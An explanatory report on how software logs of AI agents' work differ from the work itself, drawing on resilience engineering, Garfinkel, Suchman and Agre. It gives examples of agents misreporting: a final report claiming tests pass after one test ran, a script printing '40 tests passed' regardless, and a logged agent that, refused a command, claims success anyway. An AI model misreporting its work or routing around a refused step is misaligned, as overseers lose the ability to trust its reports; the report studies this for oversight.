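# Work-as-logged: how software records of AI work differ from the work itself

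## The varieties of work and the records AI agents leave

Resilience engineering is a branch of safety research that studies how complex systems, such as hospitals, air traffic control and power plants, cope with events that nobody planned for. A basic distinction in the field is between work-as-imagined, which is what people assume about how their own or others' work is or should be done, and work-as-done, which is how the work is actually done under real conditions. The two usually overlap but do not match exactly. A manager who writes a procedure, or an investigator who reads it after an accident, relies on a mental picture of the work that may be wrong in ways they cannot see from a desk.

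AI agents give the distinction a new use. An agent is an AI model that acts in a loop: it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Agents can work for hours with nobody watching, and people then learn what happened from records that software made along the way. Those records can be so detailed that they are easy to take for the work itself, and the older vocabulary helps people ask whether the two are the same.

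### Imagined work and actual work

The idea predates resilience engineering by half a century. In *L'analyse du travail* (1955), a founding text of French ergonomics, André Ombredane and Jean-Marie Faverge distinguished the work that procedures prescribe (*le travail prescrit*) from the work that people carry out (*le travail réalisé*). Steven Shorrock, a psychologist and human factors specialist, thinks the idea arguably began a decade earlier, in 1940s analyses of aircraft accidents that compared the imagined use of a cockpit with its actual operation. *Fallacies of Work as Imagined* (2019), a post on the healthcare blog Hodges' Model, reproduces his account. Thompson, Shapiro and Ponton also cite Leplat and Hoc's 1983 distinction between task and activity in *The importance of understanding work-as-done* (2023).

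The English pair of terms appeared in the first discussions of resilience engineering, which Sidney Dekker chronicled in 2006. Some later work, such as *Exploring how patient involvement is enacted in the Swedish national system*, credits the pair to the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, but Hollnagel points back to the French. His short account, *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (2017), is still the most useful one here because it explains why the gap exists.

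Part of the explanation is that people cannot imagine work without also imagining the conditions in which it happens. A procedure assumes certain staffing, equipment and time. Hollnagel calls these imagined conditions the "World-as-Imagined" and argues that precise prescription is impossible in principle as well as in practice, because the actual conditions are never fully known or controlled. Chip factories and drug manufacturers come close, at considerable cost, but most industries do not and perhaps should not try. Shorrock, quoted in pslhub's *Reflection on the varieties of human work*, similarly observes that procedures tend to assume somewhat better conditions than people find.

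Hollnagel separates egocentric work-as-imagined, a person's assumptions about their own work, from allocentric work-as-imagined, which concerns the work of others. People who plan their own day often end up doing something else, but this causes little trouble because they are there doing the work, soon notice the mismatch, and change either the plan or the work. People who write procedures for others do so in another place and at another time, often from late or obsolete information, and may never learn how the work went. Hollnagel considers it practically impossible to predict or describe how other people's work will unfold under those circumstances.

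Hollnagel notes that managers have historically resolved mismatches between planned and actual work in favour of the plan. The time-and-motion studies of Taylorism treated actual work as a less effective version of the work on paper, and "Lean" management has brought the same attitude to health care. Hollnagel would rather treat the difference as information about what shapes the work. He also regrets that organisations feel obliged to find out how work was actually done when something has gone wrong, but almost never when it has gone well. Software changes that a little, because a program that logs by default also records work that goes well, though someone still has to read the logs.

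Work-as-done has been defined inconsistently, and this matters more for AI than it did for aviation. Hollnagel's article defines it in one place as how something is actually done, and in another as "(descriptions of)" how it is done. In a later book chapter, *Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done*, Hollnagel and Clay-Williams say it represents the direct experience of the people who do the work. If a description could count as work-as-done, a good enough log would be the work, and nobody could ask how far the two diverge. Defining it as experience would require first deciding whether an AI model has any. It is safer to use the term for the activity itself, which is close to how Shorrock's own site defines it, as the work that people actually do, whether in thought, in speech or by hand.

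### Four varieties and nine proxies

In *The Varieties of Human Work*, a 2016 essay, Shorrock distinguished four varieties of work: work-as-imagined, work-as-done, work-as-prescribed and work-as-disclosed. The first two don't cover a rule book or what a nurse tells an inspector, since neither is an assumption in someone's head or the activity itself. Work-as-prescribed is work as set down in rules, procedures, checklists and job descriptions. For an AI agent, it also includes prompts, the written instructions the model receives. Work-as-disclosed is what people say or write about work, whether or not they do it themselves. According to Shorrock, it can differ from the activity because the speaker may not know the work well, may find the details hard to convey, or may fear the consequences of telling.

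A case in HindSight's *More Views from Elsewhere* (2017) shows all four varieties of work. Craig McIlhenny, a urological surgeon, describes operating theatres that use lasers. A laser protection supervisor at a distant site writes the safety policy, usually when the hospital buys the machine, and never updates it. This policy is the prescribed work, and the supervisor imagines that staff follow it to the letter. The theatre team works around the policy where it is impractical, but when the supervisor visits, the team says that everyone follows every rule. The prescribed, imagined and disclosed work therefore match each other but differ from the work done, and checking the documents against interviews would not reveal the difference.

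Shorrock then treated everything except work-as-done as a proxy, a representation that people use in place of the activity when they want to understand or change it. In *Proxies for work-as-done*, a series of posts from 2020, Shorrock writes that practically every attempt to study or redesign work relies on proxies. The list had grown to nine by *Mind the Gap*, a set of lecture slides (Shorrock, 2021): work-as-imagined, -prescribed, -disclosed, -observed, -measured, -analysed, -judged, -simulated and -instructed. The same nine surround work-as-done in *Work-as-Done, Proxies & Archetypes* (Shorrock, 2024), so the list seems to have settled.

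Shorrock (2023), in *Who Are We to Judge?*, gives data logs as an example of work-as-measured, and puts video recordings under work-as-observed and investigation reports under work-as-analysed. He calls all of these proxies because the activity is gone once it is over and no recording of it is complete, partly because much work happens in the head. Coverage is also uneven, since aircraft have flight deck recorders but the offices where people made the earlier decisions have none.

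A measurement can be more reliable than a worker's own account. The same pages of *HindSight* include a case from Ken Spearpoint, a consultant nurse, about resuscitation after cardiac arrest. Retrospective data showed that clinicians almost always push too much air or oxygen into the patient's lungs. They know that this is harmful and can explain why when asked, but they do it unintentionally, without noticing, and do not usually recognise it afterwards. Even an honest interview would not have revealed this. Logs are a proxy that can capture what workers do without being aware of it, which is the best reason to want them for any worker, human or not.

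### How an agent works

An AI agent is built around a model, in most current systems a large language model, which takes in text and generates more text. The model cannot open a file or run a program by itself. The software around it, called the scaffold (or harness), does that. The two work in a loop, and a single turn goes roughly as follows.

1. The scaffold builds the model's input: standing instructions known as the system prompt, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and whatever has happened so far.
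2. The model generates a reply. This may contain a tool call, a structured request to run a command, edit a file, search or use a service.
3. The scaffold runs the tool call, if its permissions allow, and obtains a tool result: the text or data that goes back to the agent.
4. The scaffold adds the call and the result to the input, and the loop starts again. It ends when the model replies without a tool call, normally with a closing message, the final report.

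Many models also generate reasoning text before they act or answer. A record may include all of that text, a summary of it, or none of it.

The scaffold handles every message in both directions, so it usually writes the log (the general word for any stored software record of an agent's work). There are two main kinds of log. A transcript keeps the text of messages, tool calls and tool results in order. A trace arranges the same session as a tree of timed operations, which engineers call spans. The top span covers the whole task, and below it is a span for each model call and each tool call. Each span has a start time, an end time and perhaps an error code, which makes slow steps easy to find. A trace may leave out the text that passed between model and tool, so it is much closer than a transcript to the "data logs" that Shorrock had in mind.

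Logs of AI agents' work vary widely in how much they record. The auditing framework in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) uses a logging extension that the agent cannot see. For each run, it stores the system prompt, the complete input before every model call, the request as sent to the model's provider, all tool definitions and calls, and every change to files in the workspace. A researcher can then look up what the model received at a given step instead of guessing from its answer. The job logs in *GH-AWTrace* (2026), a dataset of agent runs on the code-hosting site GitHub, record less. They can include the agent's visible messages, tool calls and responses, but in the cases the paper presents, the prompt appears only as a file path and a size, so a reader can follow what the agent did but cannot read its instructions.

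### One small task

An invented example shows how these texts relate. A program that converts written dates fails one of its tests. Given 03/04/2026, the code returns 4 March, but the test's expected result is 3 April. A developer gives the problem to an agent.

| Text | Content | Variety of work |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Fix the failing date test. Do not edit the test, and make sure nothing else breaks. | Work-as-prescribed |
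| Stated plan | I will run the test, correct the date code, then run the whole test suite. | Work-as-disclosed, about work still to come |
| Log (abridged) | Runs the test: error, package missing. Installs the package: long output, middle part cut. Runs the test: fails. Reads the date code. Edits one line. Runs the same test: passes. | Work-as-logged |
| Final report | I corrected the order of day and month. Tests now pass. | Work-as-disclosed |

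The developer's work-as-imagined, in Hollnagel's sense, has no row because nobody wrote it down. But the instruction implies that the developer imagined a machine that could run the test. That assumption proved false at the first command, and the agent had to install a package that neither the instruction nor the plan mentioned.

An agent's stated plan is hard to classify. It takes the place that egocentric work-as-imagined would have for a person, and the first error message corrects it just as quickly. But the agent wrote the plan for a reader, and the plan may not reflect anything like an assumption, so disclosure is the more cautious label.

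The log is useful for checking the final report. The agent planned to run the whole test suite, but the log records only one test, run three times. The report's claim that "Tests now pass" is true of that test but unsupported for the rest, and the developer, who asked that nothing else break, would want to know that. The report also omits the installation.

Suppose the installer also replaced an older version of a second package, which another program on the machine depends on, and the scaffold cut the line reporting this from the output. The replacement is part of work-as-done, but it appears in none of the four texts. Comparing them therefore cannot reveal it, just as comparing documents with interviews would not have revealed the laser policy. Detecting the replacement would require an independent recorder, which is a recording mechanism outside both the agent and its scaffold, such as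 one in the operating system.

Real logs also mix recorded events with the agent's own claims. In one GitHub run that *GH-AWTrace* reproduces, an agent had to sort a reported issue and publish a summary. Its first attempt to publish was refused because the rules did not permit the command. The agent wrote that it would try a different approach, and then that it had published the summary successfully. The scaffold recorded the refusal, but the only evidence of success in the lines the paper prints is the agent's own statement. The two entries are a few lines apart, and a hurried reader could easily give them equal weight.

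### Work-as-logged

Work-as-logged is work as it appears in records that software produces while the work is under way. The term seems to have no established use elsewhere. Shorrock's work-as-measured is the closest existing term, and a reader could fairly ask why this report does not use it instead.

This report uses "work-as-logged" rather than "work-as-measured" mainly because an agent's transcript mixes several kinds of record. It contains the instruction (work-as-prescribed), the plan and final report (work-as-disclosed), and measurements in the ordinary sense, such as exit codes and timings. "Measured" suggests that everything in the file is an instrument reading, but much of a transcript is the agent's own account of itself. "Work-as-observed" fits worse, because an observer can choose what to look at next, while a log's contents depend on what its designers decided to store. Thompson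 and colleagues do not make this distinction, and count video and organisational metrics among the ways researchers can directly observe practice.

Researchers who write about agent logs already define them as something less than the activity, if one reads the definitions closely. For *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), activity logs are records of "certain inputs and outputs of an agent", and the word "certain" concedes a selection. *AgentTrace* (2026), which proposes a standard format for such logs, is more formal and writes logging as a transformation:

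$$L(S:E:C) \rightarrow R$$

Here E is the content of an event while the agent runs, S is the "surface" to which the event belongs (cognitive, operational or contextual), C is the surrounding metadata, and R is the resulting structured record. R must follow the schema, preserve the order of events in time, be faithful to the agent's internal and external behaviour, and be analysable by other tools. Software can check the first condition automatically by comparing the record with the schema. Checking faithfulness requires some access to the behaviour apart from R, which the formula does not provide, and an event that was never captured as an E leaves no visible gap in the record. Faithfulness is therefore a requirement for what a log should be, and how far any particular log meets it is an empirical question.

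A log can record events accurately and still lack information a reader may want. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a tool history can establish that an agent sent a message without showing which user request authorised the recipient.

How far a log can stand in for the work therefore depends on which features of an agent's activity it records reliably enough for someone who was not there to trust, and which it loses or alters.

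## Why a record is not an observation

Long before anyone logged an AI agent, sociologists had asked why organisations' records are so often poor evidence of what happened in them. Harold Garfinkel came across the question by accident while studying how a psychiatric outpatient clinic in Los Angeles chose which applicants to treat. He and his colleagues planned to get the answer from the clinic's case folders, but much of the information they needed was missing. *"Good" Organizational Reasons for "Bad" Clinic Records* (1967), a chapter he wrote with Egon Bittner, argues that the staff had kept adequate records for a different purpose and had not been careless.

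The chapter contrasts actuarial and contractual readings of a file. The model case for an actuarial reading is a ledger of instalment payments, because a stranger who knows the bookkeeping rules can work out from it what a customer owes and how the debt came about. The clinic's folders needed a contractual reading. They held evidence that staff had dealt properly with a patient, in case anybody later asked, and a reader had to know the clinic to make sense of the brief notes inside. Filling in every box for a future researcher would have taken staff time without helping the patient. Ngin's *Recordkeeping Practices of Nurses in Hospitals* describes a similar division on hospital wards, where most of the notes that nurses find useful in their practice never enter the medical record.

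Developers build many software logs to find faults. An auditor who later uses such a log to learn who authorised a payment is using it for something it wasn't designed for, much as Garfinkel was with the folders. Software logs also need an informed reader. The search program grep, for instance, ends with exit code 1 when it finds no match, which a programmer would recognise as an ordinary result but someone unfamiliar with the program could mistake for a failure.

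A therapist at a clinic decides case by case what to write down, with some thought for who may read it. A scaffold has no such discretion. If it cuts long outputs at a fixed length, it does so in every session, and anyone with access to the code can find the rule. The agent, however, does choose what to put in its own messages, and it writes them for a reader.

### Plans and the events a machine can detect

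Garfinkel's folders had gaps, but Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, showed that a complete and orderly file can mislead as well. Suchman (1983) used a case from an accounting office to argue against the view, held by office researchers at the time, that office work is the execution of a prescribed sequence of steps. Staff there had to work out what had happened to a disputed invoice after some of the paperwork went missing. By the time they finished, the file looked as if they had simply followed the procedure. An orderly file was their goal, and it contained little of the work they had done to find out what happened.

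An agent's log is better in this respect. The scaffold adds entries as events occur, and the agent normally cannot tidy them afterwards, so failed attempts stay in the log.

Suchman generalized the argument in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). In one example, a canoeist studies some rapids from above and plans to keep left, pass between two rocks and then cut hard to the right. The plan helps to get the canoe into a good position, but once it is in the current, the canoeist depends on skill and on what the water does. Suchman treats plans as resources for action that do not control it. On this view, saying that an action followed a plan only restates that it had a purpose, and does not explain how the person carried it out.

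For the main study in *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman filmed pairs of first-time users operating a large photocopier with a built-in help system. Its designers had assumed that users would carry out a plan the machine could recognise. Her transcripts have separate columns for what the machine could detect and what it could not. The users talked, pointed, misread instructions and argued over what the display meant, while the machine detected button presses and changes such as a raised cover. It sometimes displayed the next instruction to people who had gone wrong several steps earlier, and they took this as a sign that all was well.

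A scaffold has about as much access to the human user as the photocopier did. It receives the typed request, but not the conversation in which two colleagues decided what to ask for. It has much better access to the agent, because everything the model takes in during a session passes through the scaffold. If anything on the agent's side is hidden from the scaffold, as the argument in front of the copier was hidden from the machine, it must be inside the model.

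Suchman's account is also a reason not to treat every departure from a plan as a fault. In the earlier example of the failing date test, the agent departed from the plan when it installed the missing package, but it could hardly have done the job otherwise.

### How an activity becomes recordable

In Garfinkel's clinic and Suchman's accounting office, the work would have gone on in much the same way whatever the record looked like. The computer scientist Philip Agre was interested in how work changes so that a computer can record it at all. In *Surveillance and capture* (1994), he uses the term "capture" for the way most computer systems depend on people to act in units that the system already has names for. This way of thinking about privacy takes its metaphors from language. The more familiar one is visual, with Big Brother watching while people carry on as before, and it describes most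 computer systems poorly because they do not watch anything.

Agre (2001), in *Changing Places*, sets out the process in five stages, with a lending library as one of the examples.

1. **Analysis.** A systems analyst studies the activity and breaks it down into things and actions. For the library these might be patrons and books, and acts such as checking a book out, returning it or declaring it missing.
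2. **Articulation.** The analyst writes a grammar that can generate every permitted sequence of those actions. This is a grammar in the strict sense of formal language theory, so in the library it might allow a return only after a loan.
3. **Imposition.** The organisation gets people to act in ways that fit the grammar. It may do this with step-by-step procedures or physical barriers. A library can install a theft detector and post a guard by the door, so that no book leaves the building unless someone has checked it out.
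4. **Instrumentation.** The organisation installs the means of recording, such as bar codes on the books and a scanner at the desk. This can happen along with imposition or much later.
5. **Elaboration.** The records accumulate and people find uses for them, including surveillance, marketing, advice and the evaluation of performance.

The third stage explains why even an accurate record can't substitute for watching. The library's database is reliable about loans largely because the guard and the detector make it hard to take a book out without borrowing it. But somebody who reads a whole book at the shelf and puts it back does not appear in the database. Better scanners would not help, because the grammar has no action for reading at the shelf.

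The word "capture" makes this easy to miss, as the 1994 article points out. Computing people say that a system captures data when it takes the data in, and that a model captures an activity when it represents the activity well. A system can take in data without representing the activity well. In *Privacy, Visibility, Transparency, and Exposure*, the legal scholar Julie Cohen makes a related complaint about privacy law, that visual metaphors make surveillance sound like passive observation when it actively produces categories and norms.

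Capture also creates extra work. A system can do more with records that have more structure, but somebody has to supply that structure. People may resist the added effort or use the system superficially. Agre's example is software for recording why designers made each choice. If it requires them to divide their reasons into very small units, the records may be excellent for later searching, but entering them slows the design work.

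### Tool calls as a grammar of action

AI agents fit this model better than librarians do. The designer of a scaffold does the analysis and articulation by choosing a set of tools, such as tools for reading files, editing them, searching and running commands, and defining each tool's name and arguments. The scaffold may also have rules about order, such as refusing an edit to a file that the agent has not yet read.

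Imposition requires no separate enforcement, because the model can affect files or services only by generating a call that the scaffold can parse, and a malformed call produces an error. Instrumentation takes little extra work for the same reason. Agre remarks that it is straightforward when people work entirely through electronic tools, because the grammar then corresponds directly to their commands. An agent always works this way, and the code that runs a call can also store it.

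A good argument for trusting agent logs is that the agent does not write the entries. When it uses the edit tool, it cannot skip logging the edit in the way a librarian can skip scanning a friend's book.

The common tool that runs commands weakens the argument a good deal, because it counts as a single action in the grammar but a command can do almost anything. Suppose an agent has to rename a function that appears in forty files. If it uses the edit tool, the log will contain at least forty calls, each with a file name. If it runs a one-line command instead, the log will contain one entry, perhaps with no output. Both logs are accurate, but someone who counts edit calls to measure how much the agent changed will get at least forty from one and zero from the other. Scripts raise the same difficulty, because the log has only the script's text and whatever it printed, and the reader has to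 infer the rest.

The concern about reorganised work applies less well to agents. People lent books before bar codes, so one can ask what bar codes changed, but an agent's file editing has no earlier, unrecorded form to compare it with. If anyone's habits change, it is the people around the agent who change theirs. For example, a developer who used to mention a bug to a colleague in person now has to write it down as a task.

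It is easy to log that an agent made a tool call, but harder to establish why. A designer could add a "reason" field to every tool definition, and the agent would fill it in each time. The log would then resemble the finely structured record of design choices that was so hard to get from people. But each reason would be the agent's own statement about its action, so even a required field would collect disclosures rather than measurements.

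Much of what people want to know about a session is not part of any grammar. Agre gives the example of a device that helps people run a meeting. The device would need to detect when the small talk had ended and the meeting had begun, which the participants settle among themselves as they go. Designers can restrict the device to what sensors and existing software already register, make the participants conform to a finer grammar, or have the device infer the start from rough correlates. Such inferences do little harm when mistakes have minor consequences, as with a public display that treats a passer-by's glance as interest in the topic on screen, but they cause trouble once the results matter to somebody. A dashboard makes the same kind of inference when it labels part of an agent's session "debugging" because the log has several test runs in a row.

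### Work that the categories leave out

A set of categories also affects which work people notice and credit. Star and Strauss (1999), in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, argue that no work is visible or invisible in itself. People always see it through selected indicators, such as straining muscles or a finished object, and which indicators count can be negotiated.

Talking About Organizations, a podcast on organisation theory, summarises Star and Strauss's argument that sometimes the product of work is visible but the worker is not. Their example is domestic work, where everyone can see that the house is clean but employers treat the cleaner as a "non-person". Nursing is more often the reverse. Patients and doctors can see the nurse, but much of what nurses do goes unnoticed. Star and Strauss discuss a project by nursing researchers in Iowa to classify nursing interventions, which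 named tasks that hospital information systems had left out. The names brought recognition but also made it easier for managers to count the tasks and compare the people doing them.

Formal descriptions of work are most likely to omit the tasks that get a job back on track after something unexpected. An agent's log captures these tasks better than most human records do, because the scaffold stores a repair in the same way as a planned step. The log includes the error message, the missing package and the second attempt.

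A log usually leaves out other people's work. Someone set up the machine and wrote the tests, and someone may have corrected the agent's code after the session ended. A manager who judges the agent's productivity from its log alone may credit the agent with all of this work. The politics of the nursing case are also different, because nurses pressed for their own categories and had something to gain and lose. Developers, customers and auditors, not the agent, decide what its log will contain, and they may want different things.

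### What observers learned from maritime pilots

A field study of shipping, published in 2017 by Linda de Vries of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, gives a better idea of what an observer can add. Maritime pilots board ships to guide them through difficult waters, and operators of vessel traffic services give similar help from shore by radar and radio. De Vries held group discussions and interviews with both, then visited ships and traffic centres in four countries for between two hours and a day at a time.

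For these workers, success mostly means that nothing happens, and their main measure of it was "no incidents". A record of outcomes for a good year would therefore be nearly blank. Yet operators in one area said that 20 to 25 vessels had headed for shallow water in the previous year, and each could have run aground.

De Vries found some of the work that the records leave out. One operator had learned that when crews are asked to turn because of shallow water, they often agree but carry on, since they think they have plenty of time. So the operator sets the display to project each ship's course ten minutes ahead and tells the crew how many minutes they have before they run aground. In fog, operators in an area with too few cameras call people at a lighthouse and ask how far they can see. Another operator decided from the first radio call that a ship would be trouble and warned colleagues,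 and the ship later turned up on the wrong side of the fairway. Pilots make small talk on the bridge because they need the captain to trust them.

Comparing all this with a bare record of outcomes slightly understates what records can capture. A recording of the radio channel would include the five-minute warning, but not the reason for its wording, which de Vries learned because there was someone to ask.

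Her questions also changed during the study. For each site visit she wrote a list of topics without fixed questions, and events during the visit prompted new questions. She also followed up points from one part of the study in the next. For instance, after the pilots kept referring to particular places to explain themselves, she had the traffic operators draw maps of their areas on a whiteboard.

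The study has its own weaknesses as evidence of work-as-done. It involved fewer than twenty people, apart from some students in a training session, and de Vries describes the choice of sites and participants as partly opportunistic. Much of what she reports is what people told her, which is work-as-disclosed. She made no audio recordings aboard the ships, so her notes and pictures are all that remain of those visits. Once an observation is over, anyone who was not there has to rely on a record of it.

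### Where observation and logs differ

The table sets out the differences for an AI agent's session.

| | Observation | Log |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects what to take in? | The observer, on the spot | Mostly the people who designed and configured the scaffold |
| When do they have to choose? | At any time while the work goes on | Before the session starts |
| Can anyone ask a further question? | Yes, by asking the worker or looking somewhere else | Yes, but only the stored data can answer it |
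| How much context is there? | Whatever the observer notices, including things nobody expected to matter | Whatever the designers chose to store |
| Does a missing entry mean that nothing happened? | Only if the observer was looking in the right place | Only if the scaffold always records that kind of event |

Thompson and colleagues would probably dispute the third row, because they count recordings as a way of observing work-as-done. In one of their projects, three fixed cameras filmed simulated job interviews. The researchers had no hypotheses in advance and meant to bring new questions to the footage later. Records have a considerable advantage here, since a reader can return to the same minute as often as necessary and a second reader can check the first. But the footage shows only what was in front of the cameras, whereas an observer in the room could have walked round the table.

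The same messages can be part of an observation or serve only as a record. If a developer reads an agent's messages as they arrive, becomes suspicious and opens the affected file, the developer is observing, because they can choose what to look at next. A colleague who reads the messages the next morning has only a record. Running the agent again on the same task would produce another session, in which the agent might act differently.

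The last row of the table allows some arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone opens the log, that a certain event took place. Let *c* be the chance that the log would contain an entry for the event if it did take place. Assuming that the log has no false entries, the probability that the event took place even though there is no entry is

$$P(\text{event} \mid \text{no entry}) = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)}$$

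Suppose *p* is 20%. If *c* is 95%, a missing entry lowers the probability to about 1.2%. If *c* is 50%, it falls only to about 11%, and if *c* is zero, it stays at 20%.

For calls to an edit tool, *c* should be close to 100% in an intact transcript, so a missing entry is good evidence that there was no call. In the date-test example, the scaffold cut the second package's replacement from the output, so *c* was zero and the missing entry was no evidence at all. A reader cannot estimate *c* from the log alone.

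### Whether work-as-logged needs its own category

A sceptic could accept all of this and see no need for a new term. Shorrock already puts data logs under work-as-measured, and what an agent writes about its work is work-as-disclosed. A log that contains both is a mixed document, like a patient's folder that contains lab results and letters, and nobody has proposed a separate term for work recorded in folders. Thompson and colleagues describe the scheme of proxies as still evolving, but it would soon become useless if every new medium added a type. On this view, a reader should treat each line of the log according to its type.

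A single log entry can combine information from two sources. Suppose an agent saves a change in the version-control system Git with the note "fixed date bug, all tests pass". The scaffold supplies the time and the name of the tool, and the agent supplies the command, including the note. The entry is good evidence that the agent issued the command and wrote those words, but very weak evidence that the tests pass.

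Tool results can be more misleading. An agent might write a short script whose last line prints "40 tests passed" whether or not any test has run. The scaffold runs the script and accurately stores the output as a tool result. Readers expect tool results to contain measurements, but the agent wrote this text itself. Someone who sorts the log by field will classify it as work-as-measured, and will discover the mistake only by tracing the output back to the script.

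Tool calls fit neither of the older categories well. When a nurse gives a drug, the note in the patient's folder is separate from the act. With a tool call, the request that starts the action is also what the log keeps as its record. A tool call is closer to the scan at the library desk, which both makes the loan and records it.

A sceptic can reply that we only need better labels showing who composed each field, not a new variety of work. That is right for a bare trace, which contains only timings and error codes and can be called "work-as-measured". But neither "work-as-measured" nor "work-as-disclosed" suits a transcript. Calling the whole file measured would imply that the agent's claims are as reliable as the timestamps next to them, while calling it disclosed would mean disregarding good evidence about what the agent did. A separate term avoids both mistakes, though readers still have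 to find out who composed each part.

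## Whether a complete transcript would be the work itself

The difference between work-as-logged and work-as-done would matter much less if a log could be complete. Nobody expects that from records of human work, but an AI agent's model takes in text, generates text and affects the outside world only through tool calls. One could argue that a transcript with every message, call and result leaves nothing out and is therefore the work itself.

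### The claim in formal terms

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software then picks one. A setting called the temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token.

Let $c_t$ be the context at step *t*, meaning everything the model receives for that call, and let $a_t$ be the action, meaning everything it generates in reply. An agent's loop then has three parts:

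$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t)$$

$$(o_t,\; e_{t+1}) = E(a_t,\; e_t)$$

$$c_{t+1} = f(c_t,\; a_t,\; o_t)$$

In the top line, the model samples an action from a probability distribution that depends on the context, the sampling settings and the model's weights *θ* (the numbers it learned in training). In the middle line, the tool call acts on the outside world in state $e_t$, producing a tool result $o_t$ and leaving the world in a new state. In the bottom line, the scaffold builds the next context. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the top line to train agents, since a trainer has to know exactly which input each reply came from. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary, describes the rest of the loop in much the same way.

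If a log holds every context exactly, together with the model version and the sampling settings, anyone with a copy of the model can compute the probability of each action and of any alternative. If the log also holds the state of the random number generator, they can repeat the random draws. Hydari and Iqbal provide a program that runs two copies of GPT-2, a small older model, from the same random seed. Under controlled conditions, both copies should pick the same 40 tokens, even though each pick is random.

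Records of human work fall far short of this. De Vries's vessel traffic operators relied on their displays and on memories of how earlier crews had behaved, and nobody could write all of that down or return an operator to the same state to try again. A model's weights, by contrast, normally stay fixed during a session, and its only input at each call is what the scaffold and the provider's software supply. So the claim is right about something important, but whether it holds for actual logs depends on several premises.

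### What the model received

Most logs store text, but the model works on tokens, and the same text can correspond to different tokens. In an example from He and colleagues, a model generates "having" as the two tokens "h" and "aving". On the next turn the scaffold sends the conversation back as text, and the server may divide the word into "hav" and "ing". The template that turns a list of messages into one long input can also drop things, such as a marker that showed where earlier reasoning began. Software that parses tool calls sometimes repairs their syntax, which changes the text itself. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a special control token leaks into a reply as visible characters, which the model then receives as ordinary text on later turns.

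These differences are usually small. In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (2026) converted the outputs of four models to text and back, which altered up to 5.2% of outputs but never more than 0.08% of tokens. A reader who wants to know which files an agent edited can ignore these changes, but they matter to someone recomputing exact probabilities.

A log can also mislead by containing more than the model's context did. When a session grows long, many scaffolds replace the early part with a summary, and some give parts of the task to new agents with fresh contexts. In the training runs that He and colleagues report for a coding agent, only 36% of sessions formed a single unbroken sequence of tokens. If a user says in the first minute not to touch a certain folder, and a later summary omits this, the full transcript still contains the instruction. A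 reader may then conclude that the agent ignored the instruction, when it was no longer in the model's context.

A log can store the contexts exactly. The server in *Miles v0.1* (2026), a system for training models, keeps the token IDs of each prompt and reply along with the probabilities, because training suffers otherwise. Most people who keep logs for other purposes have less reason to do this.

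### Which model, and with which settings

The model name in a log does not establish which computation took place. Several companies serve the open-weight model Kimi K2, and *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that in tests by the model's developer, some of them reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference version on rough measures of tool use. Faults also occur when a developer serves its own closed model. InfoQ (2025) summarises Anthropic's account of three overlapping faults in its service that summer, including a routing error that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour and a fault caused by a compiler bug. A customer's log from those weeks would still have contained the usual model name.

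The scaffold can also record wrong values in fields that a reader would take for measurements. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) analysed nearly 3,000 logged runs of agents on invented financial tasks. For the Claude models, the logs gave the temperature as zero, but the requests had omitted it, so the provider's default applied. The same scaffold filled in a standard decision, such as "investigate", whenever it could not find one in the agent's reply, and the logs do not distinguish these from decisions the agent made.

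### Reasoning text and the computation behind it

In the formal loop, the action includes any reasoning text that the model generates before its tool call. Many logs omit this text because the provider withholds or summarises it, so they lack part of the action. The missing part can be what set the session's direction. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compares two runs of one model on the same bug in Django, a web framework. The reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and eventually put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory and succeeded. Without the reasoning text, the two logs would not differ until the first search command.

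Even the full reasoning text leaves out the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes for every token. Apart from rounding errors, the activations depend only on the tokens and the weights, so anyone who has both can recompute them by running the recorded tokens through the model. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) supports this, finding that activations on the prompt hardly change with the number of requests a server processes together. The developer of a closed model can therefore recover the activations from a complete transcript, but outsiders cannot because they do not have the weights.

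Two qualifications apply even to the developer. First, if somebody has edited an agent's message in the log, the model will compute ordinary activations for the edited version. Karvonen and colleagues, writing about providers who might cheat, point out that matching activations show that the text and the numbers are consistent, but not that the model generated the text. Second, a transcript can determine a computation without explaining it. The inputs to a tax program determine every figure it calculates, but reading them doesn't show how the program treats capital gains.

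### The world beyond the tool call

The outside world, $e_t$, does not appear in the top line of the loop. The argument for completeness works as well as it does because the model has access to the world only through its context, so a log that fixes the context fixes the model's behaviour, whatever the world was like. But an agent's work also includes what it does to files, databases and other people's systems, and those are in the middle line.

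A log records what a tool returned, but not everything else in the system the tool used. If an agent asks a database for a customer's balance and gets 40 pounds, the log contains that figure but not the rest of the database, or whether another program changed the balance a second later. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026), whose software records agents at each model call and tool call, write that a record holds "input and output, not the work inside it".

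A complete transcript can also omit changes that happen outside the model. In the failing date test described earlier, the scaffold cut the installer's line reporting that a second package had changed. If the installer had never printed that line, the transcript could be complete and still not record the replacement, because nothing about it would have passed between the model and the scaffold.

If the agent works inside a virtual machine, somebody can copy the disk before and after the session and compare the copies. That would reveal the replaced package, but the information would come from the disk copies, not the transcript. The method is also limited to the machine itself, so it does not cover an email that the agent sent or what the recipient did about it.

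### Three ways to replay a session

People also use logs to replay sessions. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, written at Oracle by Vispute and Kadam (2026), distinguishes three kinds of replay, which it calls narrate, mock and live.

Narrating a session means reading through the record step by step without running anything. Most investigators work this way, and it is safe and takes little effort. The reader learns what the log contains and in what order, but cannot find out what the agent would have done if a tool result had been different.

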